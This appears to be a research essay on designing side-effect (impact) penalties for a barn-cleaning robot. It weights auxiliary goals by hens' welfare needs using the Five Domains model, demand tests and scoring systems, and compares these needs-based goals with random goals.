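Adding goals for the fifth domain, mental state, such as separate functions for thirst, pain and boredom, would count the same harm more than once, because the affects in this domain result from the other four. Suppose that every entry has the same weight. If the robot blocks a drinker, the hen loses 10 under nutrition and 10 under thirst, a total of 20. If it strips the litter, she loses 10 each under behaviour, frustration and boredom, a total of 30. With only the first four domains, she would lose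 10 in either case.

Double counting is a problem because the model has many varieties of pain and only one thirst. With equal weights, the penalty for an injury would depend on how finely scientists happen to have divided up pain. If every physical entry led to exactly one feeling, all the penalties would double, and the designer could correct for this by halving λ.

There are no separate sensors for the feelings that could give the second set of goals some information of its own. Browning (2019), in *If I Could Talk to the Animals*, points out that subjective states are private, so researchers depend entirely on indirect indicators. She doesn't think this makes the research hopeless, since human psychology and other sciences also study things they can't observe directly. In the barn, though, the indicator of thirst would mostly be the drinking record that the nutrition function already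 uses, so any error in the record would count twice.

Dropping the fifth domain altogether also loses information about what an animal experiences. Mellor and colleagues note that a threat such as a predator can alter an animal's experience of pain, and that unpleasant experiences an animal cannot relieve may be worse for it than intense ones that pass quickly. Animals also remember rough treatment. A hen that the robot has hit once may panic when the robot passes at a distance that other hens ignore, and a floor plan would not show this difference between the hens.

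A designer could keep some of this by using the feelings to adjust the first four sets of goals instead of adding a fifth. The penalty for an injury might be 10 if the hen can withdraw to a quiet place and 15 if she can't. The distance at which a machine counts as close could be greater for a hen with a bad history. This is nearer to how assessors use the model. The designer would have to guess the size of each adjustment, and no one seems to have tried such adjustments in a penalty.

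### What the hen has, what she can do and how she feels

An entry in a needs framework can refer to a *provision* (something in the barn), an *opportunity* (what a particular hen can do with it), or a feeling.

| Need | Provision | Opportunity | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | There is feed in the trough | This hen can get to the trough and eat | Hunger, or pleasure in eating |
| Nesting | The barn has nest boxes | She can settle in one before she lays | Frustration, if she can't |
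| Dustbathing | There is litter on the floor | She can finish a bath in dry litter | Frustration or boredom, if she can't |
| Safety | The robot has a speed limit | She can get out of its way | Fear, or its absence |

Attainable utility measures opportunity, but most sensors in a barn detect provisions. A weight sensor under the trough, for example, shows whether there is feed. To eat within the hour, a hen must also reach the trough and not be driven off by other hens. Suppose a healthy hen has a 98 per cent chance of reaching it and a 95 per cent chance of then being left in peace, so she has a 93 per cent chance of eating. For a lame, low-ranking hen, the figures might be 60 and 50 per cent, or 30 per cent overall. If the robot parks in the aisle, the healthy hen hops round it, but the lame hen's chance of reaching the trough drops to 20 per cent and her chance of eating to 10 per cent.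 The trough is as full as before, so a penalty based on the sensor would be zero.

Counting results instead of provisions is not always better. Farmers often take the share of eggs laid in nest boxes as a sign that hens accept the nests. In an experiment reported by Canadian Poultry Magazine, hens in smaller cages laid more of their eggs in the nests but were also more aggressive. The researcher concluded that settled behaviour before laying, with less walking and more sitting, may be a better sign of welfare. An egg in a nest box shows at most that the hen preferred the box to the other places available to her, so the share will also rise if the robot makes those places worse.

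EFSA's *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* uses interrupted and attempted nesting as measures alongside the proportion of eggs outside the nest. It also warns that many floor eggs are normal in the first weeks of laying, while the birds learn to use the nests. Without a correction for this, the side-effect penalty could penalize a robot for eggs that are on the floor because the birds are inexperienced. If the penalty depends on a count of floor eggs, a cleaning robot can also lower the count by scooping them up with the droppings.

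#### Species parameters and sensors

Every function above contains numbers for hens, such as two days between dust baths or 40 minutes before laying, that don't transfer to other animals. Sows, for example, typically spend several hours building a nest on the day before they give birth. For ducks, geese and quail, EFSA's *Welfare of ducks, geese and quail on farm* suggests that pre-laying and nesting behaviour may be needs, as they are in hens, but calls the scientific evidence scarce. Ducks that cannot get to a nest lay on the floor and become more aggressive, which supports the idea but doesn't give a designer a number of minutes to put in the function.

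Even the numbers for hens depend on what researchers chose to study. *What do animals want* cautions that humans always influence the answers animals give in motivation experiments, because scientists choose which questions to ask based on their own assumptions. One such assumption is that only improvements that fit into existing housing are worth testing. A designer who takes parameters from these studies could end up with a penalty that protects what barns already offer.

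The internal variables are the hardest to observe. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an artificial agent can observe its partner's internal state directly, but a barn robot gets no such signal from a hen. A flow meter on the drinker line records only how much the whole flock has drunk. Cameras could record which hens drank if they could distinguish between a few thousand similar birds. Otherwise, the robot must estimate each hen's water deficit from the temperature and a guess at when she last drank.

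It may be enough to base a floor robot's reward on an imaginary hen rather than the real ones. The designer could specify a hen who walks slowly, can't jump, gives way to every other hen and is due to drink. The robot would then use its map to calculate whether she could still reach water, litter, a nest and a way out from any part of the barn. The calculation needs only the positions of objects and birds, which cameras can supply. It would give the wrong answer whenever a real hen was worse off than the imaginary one, for instance because she could no longer walk.

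## How to weight the needs and draw the goals

The animal penalty multiplies the hen's loss under each need by a weight, wₙ. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so a designer can also treat them as the probabilities of drawing each need as a goal. Needs frameworks list needs such as food, rest and companionship, but they don't include weights for them.

Weights are hard to interpret until the needs share a scale. The reward functions for hens produce millilitres of missing water, days without a dust bath and the probability of nesting undisturbed. A designer could rescale each need so that 0 is the hen's worst possible state and 1 is her best. Browning describes a similar scale for hunger, running from extreme starvation to complete satiety. The weight then represents how much it matters to move a hen from one end of the scale to the other, so the right weight depends on where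 the designer puts the ends. If the worst states are death from thirst for water and a night on the floor for perching, equal weights treat the two as equally bad. Perching may deserve more weight if the worst state for water is only an hour without a drink.

### Equal weights

A designer with no evidence about the weights might give every need equal weight, or give every domain equal weight and divide it among its needs. The table applies both schemes to a list of ten needs for hens. It leaves out the fifth domain to avoid counting harms twice.

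| Domain | Needs on the list | Domain's share if needs are equal | Domain's share if domains are equal | Weight of each need if domains are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Water, feed | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Physical environment | Dry resting place, clean air | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Health | Being free of injury and disease | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Behavioural interactions | Nesting, dustbathing, perching, foraging, getting away from threats | 50% | 25% | 5% |

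Weighting every need equally gives water and dustbathing 10 per cent each, while weighting every domain equally gives water two and a half times as much weight as dustbathing. Both ratios depend only on how many needs someone listed under each domain, not on anything about hens.

The wording of a list can also change the weights. In the Five Freedoms, pain, injury and disease form a single entry with 20 per cent of the weight. If the designer splits it into three entries, the list has seven, and the three together get 43 per cent of the weight while each of the other freedoms drops from 20 to 14 per cent. Equal domain weights prevent this as long as the designer only splits entries within a domain. But counting the fourth domain's three kinds of interaction as separate domains would raise behaviour from a quarter of the total weight to half.

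Listing more needs also weakens the protection of each one. The deduction for harming a need depends on its weight multiplied by λ, the overall strength of the penalty. If a designer increases the number of equally weighted needs from five to ten, the deduction for blocking a drinker halves unless λ doubles.

### Random weights

A designer who doesn't trust any single set of weights can draw many sets at random. The usual tool is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which produces weights that are never negative and add to one. For five needs, its simplest form is like cutting a stick at four random points and using each piece's share of the length as a weight. One draw might give water 41 per cent and litter 3 per cent, but over many draws each need averages 20 per cent.

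The distribution has one setting for each need, also called α but unrelated to the learning rate. A need's average weight is its own α divided by the sum of all five. Setting every α to 1 gives the random cuts. With every α at 10, a need's weight falls between 14 and 26 per cent about two-thirds of the time. With every α at 0.1, a single need often gets most of the weight. The settings can also differ between needs, so if water has an α of 4 and the other four have 1 each, water's weight averages 50 per cent.

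Splitting a need into several entries can still raise its average weight when the weights are random. If pain, injury and disease become three entries with an α of 1 each, their combined weight again averages 43 per cent. The designer can prevent this by giving each entry a third of the original α, which leaves the distribution of their combined weight unchanged. To do this, the designer must first decide which entries belong together.

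When a penalty is a weighted sum, averaging it over many random sets of weights gives the same result as using the average weights from the start, so the averaging is unnecessary. Random draws are more useful for finding out how much a decision depends on the weights.

Suppose, with invented figures, that removing the last litter earns the cleaning robot a reward of 0.1 and takes a hen's ability to dustbathe from 1 to 0, that nothing else changes, and that λ is 1. The robot will leave the litter alone if dustbathing has a weight above 0.1, as it does when five needs have equal weights of 0.2. With random cuts, the weight is above 0.1 in only 66 per cent of draws. To protect the litter in 95 per cent of draws, the designer would have to raise λ to about 8. With equal weights, the robot would then give up a reward of 0.1 to avoid a loss of just 6 per cent in any one need, and it might hardly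 clean at all.

### When to sample

Attainable utility preservation uses a sample of goals because nobody could list every possible reward function. Five needs are easy to list, and sampling them can do harm by leaving some out. If a designer draws five goals, and each is equally likely to be any of the five needs, the chance that none of them is water is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The chance of drawing every need exactly once is below 4 per cent.

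With thirty draws, the default number in the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the chance of missing water is only 0.1 per cent. But water could easily come up four times in one sample and eight times in another, which would double the penalty for blocking access to water purely by chance. The designer can avoid both problems by including all five needs and assigning their weights directly.

Sampling is more useful for uncertain numbers inside the reward functions. For example, the dustbathing counter starts to add a penalty after two days without a bath. If the right number is equally likely to be one day or three, the penalty on the second day would be either 1 or 0, averaging 0.5, but a designer who used the average threshold of two days would get 0. The designer can work out both cases for one uncertain threshold, but twenty thresholds with three possible values each have about 3.5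 billion combinations, so a random sample is the practical choice.

When the designer doesn't know which animals the robot will meet, each draw should likewise choose a species first and then use that species' full list of needs and parameters, because drawing species and parameters separately could give a duck a hen's nesting time.

The designer must also decide how much each species counts. Browning sees no objective way to convert units of a lion's welfare into units of a lungfish's. She suggests measuring each animal's improvement as a share of its own welfare range and giving the ranges equal moral value. On this basis, logs and other furniture that improve the lives of ten lungfish by 20 per cent each might be preferable to floor heating that improves one lion's life by 30 per cent. Browning presents this as a moral principle for cases where nobody can measure the difference, so a designer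 who adopted it for hens and rats would be making an ethical choice.

### What animals will pay

A *demand test* measures how much work or other hardship an animal will accept to reach a resource, so it can give some evidence for the weights. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) tested what mink would do to get things that farms don't give them. According to *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, a version of the same paper, farmed mink live in wire cages about 90 cm long, 40 cm wide and 30 cm high, with a nest box, water and a paste-like food.

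The researchers gave eight male and eight female mink an ordinary cage each and seven extra compartments. One compartment had a pool of water, and another had a different new object every day, such as a traffic cone. To get into a compartment, a mink had to push against a weight. Science News' *Consumer survey* reports that the mink pushed a total of 17 per cent more weight to reach the pool than their second choice. When the researchers blocked the pool, the stress hormone cortisol in the animals' urine rose by 50 per cent, according to Scientific American's *How to Keep Mink Happy*. Breeders had kept these mink's ancestors in captivity for 70 generations, yet the animals were still strongly motivated to swim.

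Weighting these two resources in proportion to the effort in this test would give the pool 54 per cent and the second choice 46 per cent. The ranking alone would not show how close they were. A designer who protected only the animals' favourite resource would leave out something they wanted almost as much.

Tests on farm animals can also compare needs from different domains. Von Keyserlingk and colleagues reported in 2017 that dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed. This supports giving a behavioural need a weight close to that of a nutritional one, at least for cows that are kept in similar conditions and aren't starving.

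The timing of a test also affects the ranking. Hens value an enclosed nest highly just before they lay, so a test in the afternoon, after they have laid, could rank the nest near the bottom. A designer should therefore weight each need by how hard a hen will work to meet it when the need is active, and specify in the reward function when that is.

#### Four ways to measure demand

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, in *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, list four measures from economics:

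- *Reservation price* is the highest price the animal will pay.
- *Consumer surplus* is the area under the demand curve, which shows how much the animal uses the resource at each price.
- *Price elasticity* is how strongly use responds when the price goes up.
- *Income elasticity* is how strongly use responds when the animal has less to spend.

These measures can give different weights for the same animal. Suppose a hen visits a nest once a day at any price up to 10 units of work. She visits litter six times a day when it is free, and her visits fall linearly to zero at a price of 5. The nest's reservation price is twice the litter's, so on that measure it gets 67 per cent of the weight they share. The nest gets only 40 per cent by consumer surplus, because the area under its demand curve is 10 and the area under the litter's is 15. When the price rises from 2 to 4, her visits to the nest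 stay the same but her visits to the litter fall by two-thirds.

Reservation price seems the better measure if the robot might completely block the hen's access to a resource when she needs it. Consumer surplus also counts how often she uses the resource, which makes it better for lasting changes such as the removal of all the litter. But the reward function for dustbathing already counts the days without a bath, so weighting it by consumer surplus would count frequency twice.

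#### Comparing individuals

Hens also differ in how hard they can push. Browning discusses a similar problem with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, that are given yabbies (a kind of crayfish). Paddy's reaction scores 200 and Sneezy's 100, but across all conditions Paddy's scores range from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If the two otters can feel equally intense pleasure, they are enjoying the food about equally, because each score is a little over halfway up that otter's range. If instead the same score reflects the same feeling in both, Paddy is enjoying it about twice as much.

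Browning favours the first assumption for behaviour, because behaviour varies more with development and upbringing than indicators such as heart rate do. For a demand test, this means comparing the effort a hen makes for litter with the most effort she makes for anything. Otherwise the strongest hens in the test would have the most influence on the weights.

#### From demand to welfare

An animal that works hard to reach something is strongly motivated to get it, but inferring welfare from motivation requires an assumption. Feelings motivate behaviour in humans, and Mason and colleagues say that if other animals are similar, measuring what they prefer will reveal what gives them pleasure. The cortisol result is valuable because a mink might work hard for a pool and still not suffer without one. Even so, research on whether farmed mink need swimming water is inconclusive.

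Demand tests also cover only what an animal can perceive and act on. A hen can push a door to reach a nest, but she can't push one to make the robot disinfect its wheels between two ends of the barn. A designer who used demand alone would give disease little or no weight. Demand tests can help compare water, nests, litter and escape routes, but the designer has to weight health some other way.

Browning argues that animals probably have a common scale for comparing different feelings. A lizard that is hungry, thirsty and cold has to choose whether to eat, drink or find shelter first, and it can choose sensibly only if its brain weighs these motivations against one another. Several researchers she cites think the common scale is pleasure. She treats whether people can discover the weights on this scale as a separate question. Mellor and colleagues think it is impossible to determine the relative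 impacts of different feelings, which in their view rules out a single measure of quality of life.

Browning considers the possibility that it takes two units of pleasure to make up for one of suffering. If so, a robot that causes a hen pain should lose more reward than one that removes an equally intense pleasure. A demand test for either alone would not show this difference.

### Using the whole animal to set the weights

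Browning is more optimistic than Mellor about finding weights. She proposes combining detailed assessments of an animal's conditions with measures of how the animal is doing overall. The assessments identify what has changed, and the overall measures indicate how much the change mattered.

One overall measure is Qualitative Behavioural Assessment. Observers watch an animal and mark how nervous, alert or curious it seems on a line from minimum to maximum, and researchers convert the marks into numbers from 0 to 100. Browning reports that different observers tend to agree and that the scores correlate with other behavioural and physiological indicators. Researchers have mostly used the method on large mammals, but also on chickens.

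Another measure is a test of *cognitive bias*. For example, researchers teach an animal that a light on the right means food and a light on the left means a puff of air in its face, then switch on a light in the middle. An animal that has mostly had good experiences is more likely to act as if food is coming. Researchers have found such biases in mammals, birds, fish and honeybees.

To use these measures, a designer could compare groups of hens whose conditions differ in one respect. Suppose, as an invented example, that removing the litter lowered the overall score by 12 points and moving the drinkers farther away lowered it by 18. Litter would then get 40 per cent of their combined weight and access to water 60 per cent. But these changes are not comparable amounts of harm, because one removes all the litter while the other only makes hens walk farther for water. Depriving hens of water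 until they reached the bottom of the scale would be unethical. The results would be most reliable for small losses of the kind the experiment tested, which might be enough for everyday decisions, since a cleaning robot mostly causes small losses.

### Earlier scoring systems

In 2002, Bracke and colleagues built the closest existing equivalent to a weighted list of needs, a model that assesses the welfare of breeding sows in different housing. It covers 11 needs, including feeding, keeping a comfortable temperature and exploring, and lists 37 measurable attributes under them, such as exposure to cold or the number of novel events per week. Each attribute gets a score from 0 to 1. Eating places, for example, might score 1 if there are enough, ½ if they are limited and 0 if access is restricted. The overall score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. Other researchers later built versions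 for chickens and cows.

Bracke's weights come from the scientific literature, including studies of what animals prefer, how hard they will work to get it and how they spend their time. The weights can vary within an attribute, so extreme pain can count for much more than mild pain. Browning considers this kind of model the best available tool for determining weights, largely because it is transparent and users can update a weight when new evidence appears.

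She also identifies two weaknesses. The scoring treats the step from enough eating places to a limited number as equal to the step from limited to restricted, with no evidence that they are equally bad. The weights also rest on evidence that ranges in quality from careful preference tests to passing comments by scientists. This second weakness means that agreement between such a model and a panel of experts would be only a weak check, since both could reflect the same mistaken opinions.

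For a robot, the sow model's structure is more useful than its numbers. A designer could keep a published table with the weight of each need, the evidence for it and how the weight changes as the loss gets worse. But the designer would have to replace attributes that are provisions, such as the number of eating places, with opportunities. Some needs might also get more weight just because researchers had studied them more.

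The *Welfare Quality* framework, which assessors commonly use on farms, combines its measures in stages. It has 12 criteria under four principles: feeding, housing, health and behaviour. Assessors first combine several indicators, such as body condition or the incidence of aggressive behaviour, into a score for each criterion. They then combine the criterion scores into a score for each principle, and the principle scores into an overall result. The developers designed the mathematics to limit *compensation*, so that good results on some measures do not simply cancel out bad ones on others.

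Browning objects that the weights in Welfare Quality are opaque and appear to come from expert opinion instead of measured effects on animals. The criteria also came partly from discussions with the public. Such discussions are a reasonable way to decide what a food label should certify, but less suitable for finding out how much an animal minds losing its nest. The limit on compensation is still worth borrowing because it prevents plentiful feed from making up for an injury, and a designer can use it with different weights.

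### The dispute over scoring the Five Domains

The developers of the Five Domains model rejected numerical grading, but other researchers have used the model to produce scores. Typically, a panel of experts or stakeholders reads a summary of the evidence and grades how a procedure affects each domain. Researchers may then use the grades to rank procedures, such as different ways of killing rodents.

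Hampton and colleagues criticised this practice in 2023. *Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) reports that their concerns included how assessors combine scores, how subjective the grades are and how hard it is to infer feelings from what people can observe. Combining scores is the most serious problem for a side-effect penalty. A grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but it need not be twice as bad, so adding or averaging grades can mislead. Even with a proper scale, the domains would need weights. It is also unclear whether a second panel would give the same scores, and the choice of members could affect a panel's conclusions.

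Some researchers have responded to the critics by running panels more carefully. In *Use of an expert elicitation methodology to compare welfare impacts* (2024), Colloff and colleagues compared two ways of taking blood from wild badgers. They followed the critics' advice to report how they chose the panel, found the evidence and dealt with uncertainty, and they acknowledged that expert judgements can be biased, inaccurate or self-serving. Better reporting lets outsiders look for such bias, but it doesn't show that a different panel would agree.

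A 2025 defence of the model, *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices*, rejects overall scores. It argues that nobody has a sound basis for comparing the impacts of different affects, so combined scores are invalid however consistently assessors produce them. This also rules out claims that a period of good welfare measurably compensates for a period of poor welfare. Assessors should consider each problem and its associated feeling separately, then decide what to do about it.

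Littlewood and colleagues are more accommodating, and accept that combining indicators into an overall judgement is difficult for every approach with many dimensions, not just for the Five Domains. They think careful reporting of the process, the evidence and the assessors' confidence can largely address the concerns. They add that none of the criticisms apply when people use the related *Five Provisions* to plan an animal's care, because planning care does not involve scoring the animal's welfare.

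A side-effect penalty can't use that exemption. Suppose a robot has two ways past a group of hens: one blocks a drinker and the other disturbs a nest. Whichever it takes, its choice implies a judgement about which loss matters more, even if the designer never wrote that judgement down. An assessor can report two problems to the farmer without combining them. The robot could do the same only by stopping to ask a person, which would be sensible for rare, serious conflicts but not every few seconds.

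The objection to false precision still applies. Designers should treat the weights as their own decisions about how cautious the robot ought to be, not as measurements of how hens feel. They could also use fewer numbers. The 2025 defence suggests a worksheet that divides problems into four classes by how soon they need attention: *urgent* (immediately), *serious* (within three days), *pressing* (within three weeks) and *of concern* (within three months). A blocked drinker on a hot day would be urgent, while a shortage of litter might be pressing. The robot could avoid urgent harms first and use weights only to choose among less urgent ones.

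If avoiding urgent harms took strict priority, the robot would never move, because any movement in a crowded barn carries some risk of crushing a bird, and no amount of cleaning could justify that risk. The designer would have to set a level of risk low enough to ignore, which is another number the frameworks don't provide.

### The average or the worst-affected need

A penalty based on a weighted average can permit a large loss in one need if the others are unaffected. The table compares two invented routes for the cleaning robot, with losses scored from 0 to 1 and all needs weighted equally.

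| Route | Water | Feed | Nest | Litter | Escape | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the drinkers | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Through the middle of the barn | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A robot that minimises the average loss goes past the drinkers, even though this cuts off most of the hens' access to water, while one that minimises the largest loss goes through the middle. The second route seems better for the hens, since five minor inconveniences are probably easier to bear than thirst.

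Applied to a hen, the worst-case reward of Alamdari and colleagues would protect only the need at the lowest level. If the barn has no perches, her level for perching is 0 whatever the robot does, so the robot would have no reason to protect her water, feed or nest. Protecting the need with the largest loss avoids this problem, because the robot can't reduce her access to perches any further.

The largest loss is also less sensitive to how the designer divides the list. If an injury is listed as three entries with the same loss instead of one, the largest loss stays the same, but an equally weighted average changes. The drawback is that any single entry can determine the penalty. One mistaken need on a list of ten could stop the robot from doing anything useful, whereas an equally weighted average would give it only a tenth of the weight.

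Estimation errors also cause more trouble for this rule. Suppose an action is harmless but the robot's estimate for each need has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the apparent losses average about 0.04. The largest apparent loss is typically about 0.12 with five needs and about 0.2 with thirty. A longer list would therefore make the robot more cautious even if none of the extra needs were at risk. The rule also ignores smaller losses. Once the robot has reduced a hen's access to water by 0.6, it can reduce her access to litter by 0.5 without any further penalty.

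A combination of the two rules avoids the worst of both:

Combined penalty = (1 − k) × average loss + k × largest loss

Here k is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how heavily the penalty weights the worst-affected need. With k at 0.5, the route past the drinkers has a penalty of 0.36, compared with 0.15 for the route through the middle. The robot chooses the middle route for any k above about 0.06. Once the drinkers are blocked, damaging the litter would still increase the penalty through the average.

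The combined rule still needs a common scale. The robot can identify the largest loss only if 0.6 for water and 0.5 for litter are comparable, and a scaling mistake could lead it to protect the wrong need. Before choosing k, a designer should therefore test the robot with several plausible scales and several sets of weights, and look for cases where a small change reverses its choice.

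## What needs-based goals gain over random ones

A designer who uses random goals doesn't have to choose scales or weights. Drawing the goals from a needs framework is worth the extra work only if it changes what the robot does, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does. A constructed example with invented numbers can at least show where the two kinds of goal would lead to different behaviour.

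### Four actions in a constructed barn

One hen can reach 20 resources. Five of them are on the designer's list of needs: water, feed, a nest box, litter and a perch. The other 15 include three pallets that no hen uses and a corner where this hen likes to rest. Each auxiliary goal gives every resource a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The hen's attainable utility for a goal is the total weight of the resources she can reach, so it starts at 1 and falls as the robot takes resources away. The penalty is the average fall across the goals, multiplied by λ, which is initially 1. The robot takes an action if the task reward is larger than the penalty.

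Random goals give each of the 20 resources an average weight of 0.05. Needs-based goals give each of the five needs a weight of 0.20 and the rest zero. The robot earns 0.10 each for blocking the nest box, removing the pallets and clearing the resting corner, because each action makes some floor easier to clean. It earns less than 1 for killing the hen.

| Action | Penalty with random goals | Result | Penalty with needs-based goals | Result |
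|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the nest box | 0.05 | Done | 0.20 | Avoided |
| Removing three unused pallets | 0.15 | Refused | 0 | Done |
| Clearing the resting corner | 0.05 | Done | 0 | Done |
| Killing the hen | 1 | Avoided | 1 | Avoided |

The needs-based goals protect the nest box and still let the robot move the pallets. They don't protect the resting corner, which isn't on the list. Both kinds of goal protect the hen's life equally well, because a dead hen can't reach any goal of either kind.

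A post on TurnTrout, Turner's website, fits these results. It divides impact into *objective impact*, which matters to agents in general, and *value impact*, which matters only to agents with particular goals. For example, the extra cash from a promotion is useful for almost any goal, while the new position matters only to someone who cares about it. Death is an objective impact on a hen, and a penalty based on random goals easily detects it. Losing a nest box is mostly a value impact, since it matters a great deal to a hen about to lay and very little to an imaginary creature with random goals.

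The reward of 0.10 for blocking the nest box was convenient, because the two penalties lead the robot to act differently only for rewards between 0.05 and 0.20. If blocking the box earned 0.03, the robot would leave it alone under either penalty, and if it earned 0.30, the robot would block it under either.

### Why a larger multiplier doesn't help

With random goals, raising λ enough to protect the nest box would stop the robot from removing the pallets. Protecting the nest box from a reward of 0.10 takes a λ above 2, but the robot will remove the pallets only if λ is below about 0.67. With needs-based goals, any λ above 0.5 gives the right result for both.

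*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the same problem in a chemical plant. An AI system is rewarded for the plant's production rate and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may then choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. A high λ leaves the plant idle, and a lower one may let it release poison, because mass is the wrong measure, just as the number of resources is in the barn.

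Random goals also make it misleading to tune λ by starting high and lowering it until the robot does something useful. In the barn, a robot with random goals and a λ of 5 refuses all four actions. When λ drops below 2, the designer sees more clean floor, but only because the robot has started to block the nest box and clear the resting corner. The robot starts the harmless work on the pallets only when λ drops below 0.67. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be very small, and that a designer who lowers it in fixed steps might go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that behaves unsafely.

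The dilution gets worse as the barn gains more resources. With 200 resources, random goals give the nest box an average weight of 0.005, and protecting it requires a λ above 20. The needs-based weight stays at 0.20 however much equipment the farmer adds, because it depends only on the number of needs on the list.

These figures are averages over many random goals, and a small sample could do better or worse by luck. If the designer draws a single goal, using random cuts to set its 20 weights, there is about a 14 per cent chance that it gives the nest box more than 0.10, enough to protect it. There is about a 71 per cent chance that it gives the three pallets combined more than 0.10. A designer who drew a good goal could not recognise it without already having a view about nest boxes.

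### Mixing in some random goals

The needs-based penalty gives the resting corner no weight, so a designer might keep some random goals in case the list of needs leaves something out. If 30 per cent of the total weight goes to random goals, each listed need has a weight of 0.155 and each unlisted resource has 0.015. The table gives the penalty for each action at three values of λ. The first three actions still earn 0.10, so the robot avoids them when the penalty is higher.

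| Action | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the nest box | 0.155 | 0.465 | 1.085 |
| Removing three unused pallets | 0.045 | 0.135 | 0.315 |
| Clearing the resting corner | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| Killing the hen | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The robot stops moving pallets once λ is above 2.2, but it keeps clearing the corner until λ is above 6.7. At a λ of 3, for example, it leaves the pallets alone but still clears the corner.

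Changing the share of random goals doesn't help. Random goals give the corner the same weight as a pallet, so the penalty for removing three pallets is always three times the penalty for clearing the corner. The only way to protect the corner and still allow the harmless work is to find out that this hen likes the corner.

The mixture does protect against broad damage. With purely needs-based goals, the robot would remove all 15 unlisted resources for a reward of 0.10, since none of them has any weight. With the mixture and a λ of 1, it would remove six of them in one action but not seven. The mixture also slightly reduces the penalty for blocking the nest box, from 0.20 to 0.155. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a designer who suspects the list is incomplete, as long as λ stays low.

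### What the result depends on

The example assumes that the robot can take away one resource without affecting the others, which is not always possible in a real barn. If the robot parks in an aisle and cuts the hen off from the nest box and three other resources, the random-goal penalty is 0.20, the same as the needs-based penalty for losing the nest box alone. This illustrates the correlation argument for random goals. Needs-based goals therefore gain most when the damage is narrow, such as raking out a nest box, rather than broad, such as flooding half the barn.

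The example also treats the hen's attainable utility as a sum over everything she can reach. In the original method, an agent with a uniform random goal would go to the best of the 20 resources and stay there. If the hen did the same, she would lose only about 0.0024 on average when one resource disappeared, and protecting the nest box would take a λ above 42, so dilution is more severe in the original method than in the example. Needs-based goals would also have to change to work with the original method. A single goal that valued all five needs equally would show no loss when the nest box disappeared, because water would be just as good. The designer would need five goals, one for each need, and their average would again give a penalty of 0.20.

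With random goals, the penalty also depends on how the designer counts resources. If the three pallets count as a single pile, the hen has 18 resources with an average weight of 0.056 each. The penalty for removing the pile is then 0.056 instead of 0.15, and the robot goes ahead. In a list of requirements on TurnTrout, Turner writes that an impact measure should give roughly the same answer however an agent represents the world. Random goals fail that requirement here. Under needs-based goals the pallets have no weight, so counting them differently doesn't change the penalty, although splitting an entry on the list of needs can cause the same problem.

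Finally, the example assumes that the list is right about the pallets. If a low-ranking hen might jump onto one to get away from the others, the zero would be a mistake, and nothing in the penalty would reveal it. The example also assumes that the robot knows exactly what the hen can reach, which a real robot would have to guess.

### A penalty people can read

When the robot refuses to do something, a person should be able to find out why. With needs-based goals, the robot could record that raking the nest box would have caused a loss of 0.20, all of it under nesting. A vet could disagree with that entry. With 30 random goals, the record would contain 30 small losses, each for a goal that nobody wants.

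Krakovna made a similar point in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a measure of side effects can be independent of what humans want. She replied that designers could build preferences into one, such as through the weights on different options. She added that if they have to learn about preferences anyway, this may be no easier than teaching the system human values in general. But she thought, without much certainty, that keeping a separate part of the reward for low impact might make the whole easier to interpret.

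The robot could use the same record to decide when to ask for help. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of simply deducting it from the reward. With needs-based goals, the robot could ask questions the farmer can answer, such as whether it may block a nest box for ten minutes. It would probably have nothing useful to ask about a random goal.

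Readable weights make only part of the penalty readable. The robot still has to estimate the hen's chances of nesting before and after it acts, probably with a neural network. Those estimates can be wrong, and a list of needs wouldn't show the errors. After the puzzling SafeLife results with several goals, Turner and colleagues called for better ways to interpret the learned Q-values. Naming the goals would make interpreting them easier, because people at least know what an estimate of access to water should look like.

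### The loss of neutrality

These gains depend on telling the robot what matters, and random goals were meant to avoid the need for that. Turner and colleagues presented their method as working without assumptions about how the designers got the reward wrong. The needs-based version assumes that water, nests and litter matter to hens and that pallets don't.

A needs-based penalty still makes no assumptions about the agent's task. A designer could attach the same five goals to a robot that cleans, collects eggs or repairs the roof. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a blog post responding to Turner's later work, quotes his hope for a safeguard that restrains a powerful agent "without assuming anything about the objective", where the objective is the agent's task. The post expresses doubt that impact measures can do this. Turner's requirements on TurnTrout include both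 that a measure should work with any original goal and, separately, that it should be *value-agnostic*, meaning that calculating it doesn't require complicated information about human goals. The needs-based penalty meets the first requirement but not the second.

Turner's reason for the second requirement was that side-effect penalties are useful mainly when the attempt to give an agent the right values has failed. If the penalty depends on the same knowledge of values, both can fail together. For example, a farmer might deploy a robot to improve welfare and score it on the five listed needs. The task reward and the needs-based penalty would then both ignore the resting corner, so the penalty wouldn't correct the omission. Shared failure is less likely with the cleaning robot because its task reward has nothing to do with the list. Turner no longer supports grading impact measures against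 these requirements, but the argument about shared failures still seems sound.

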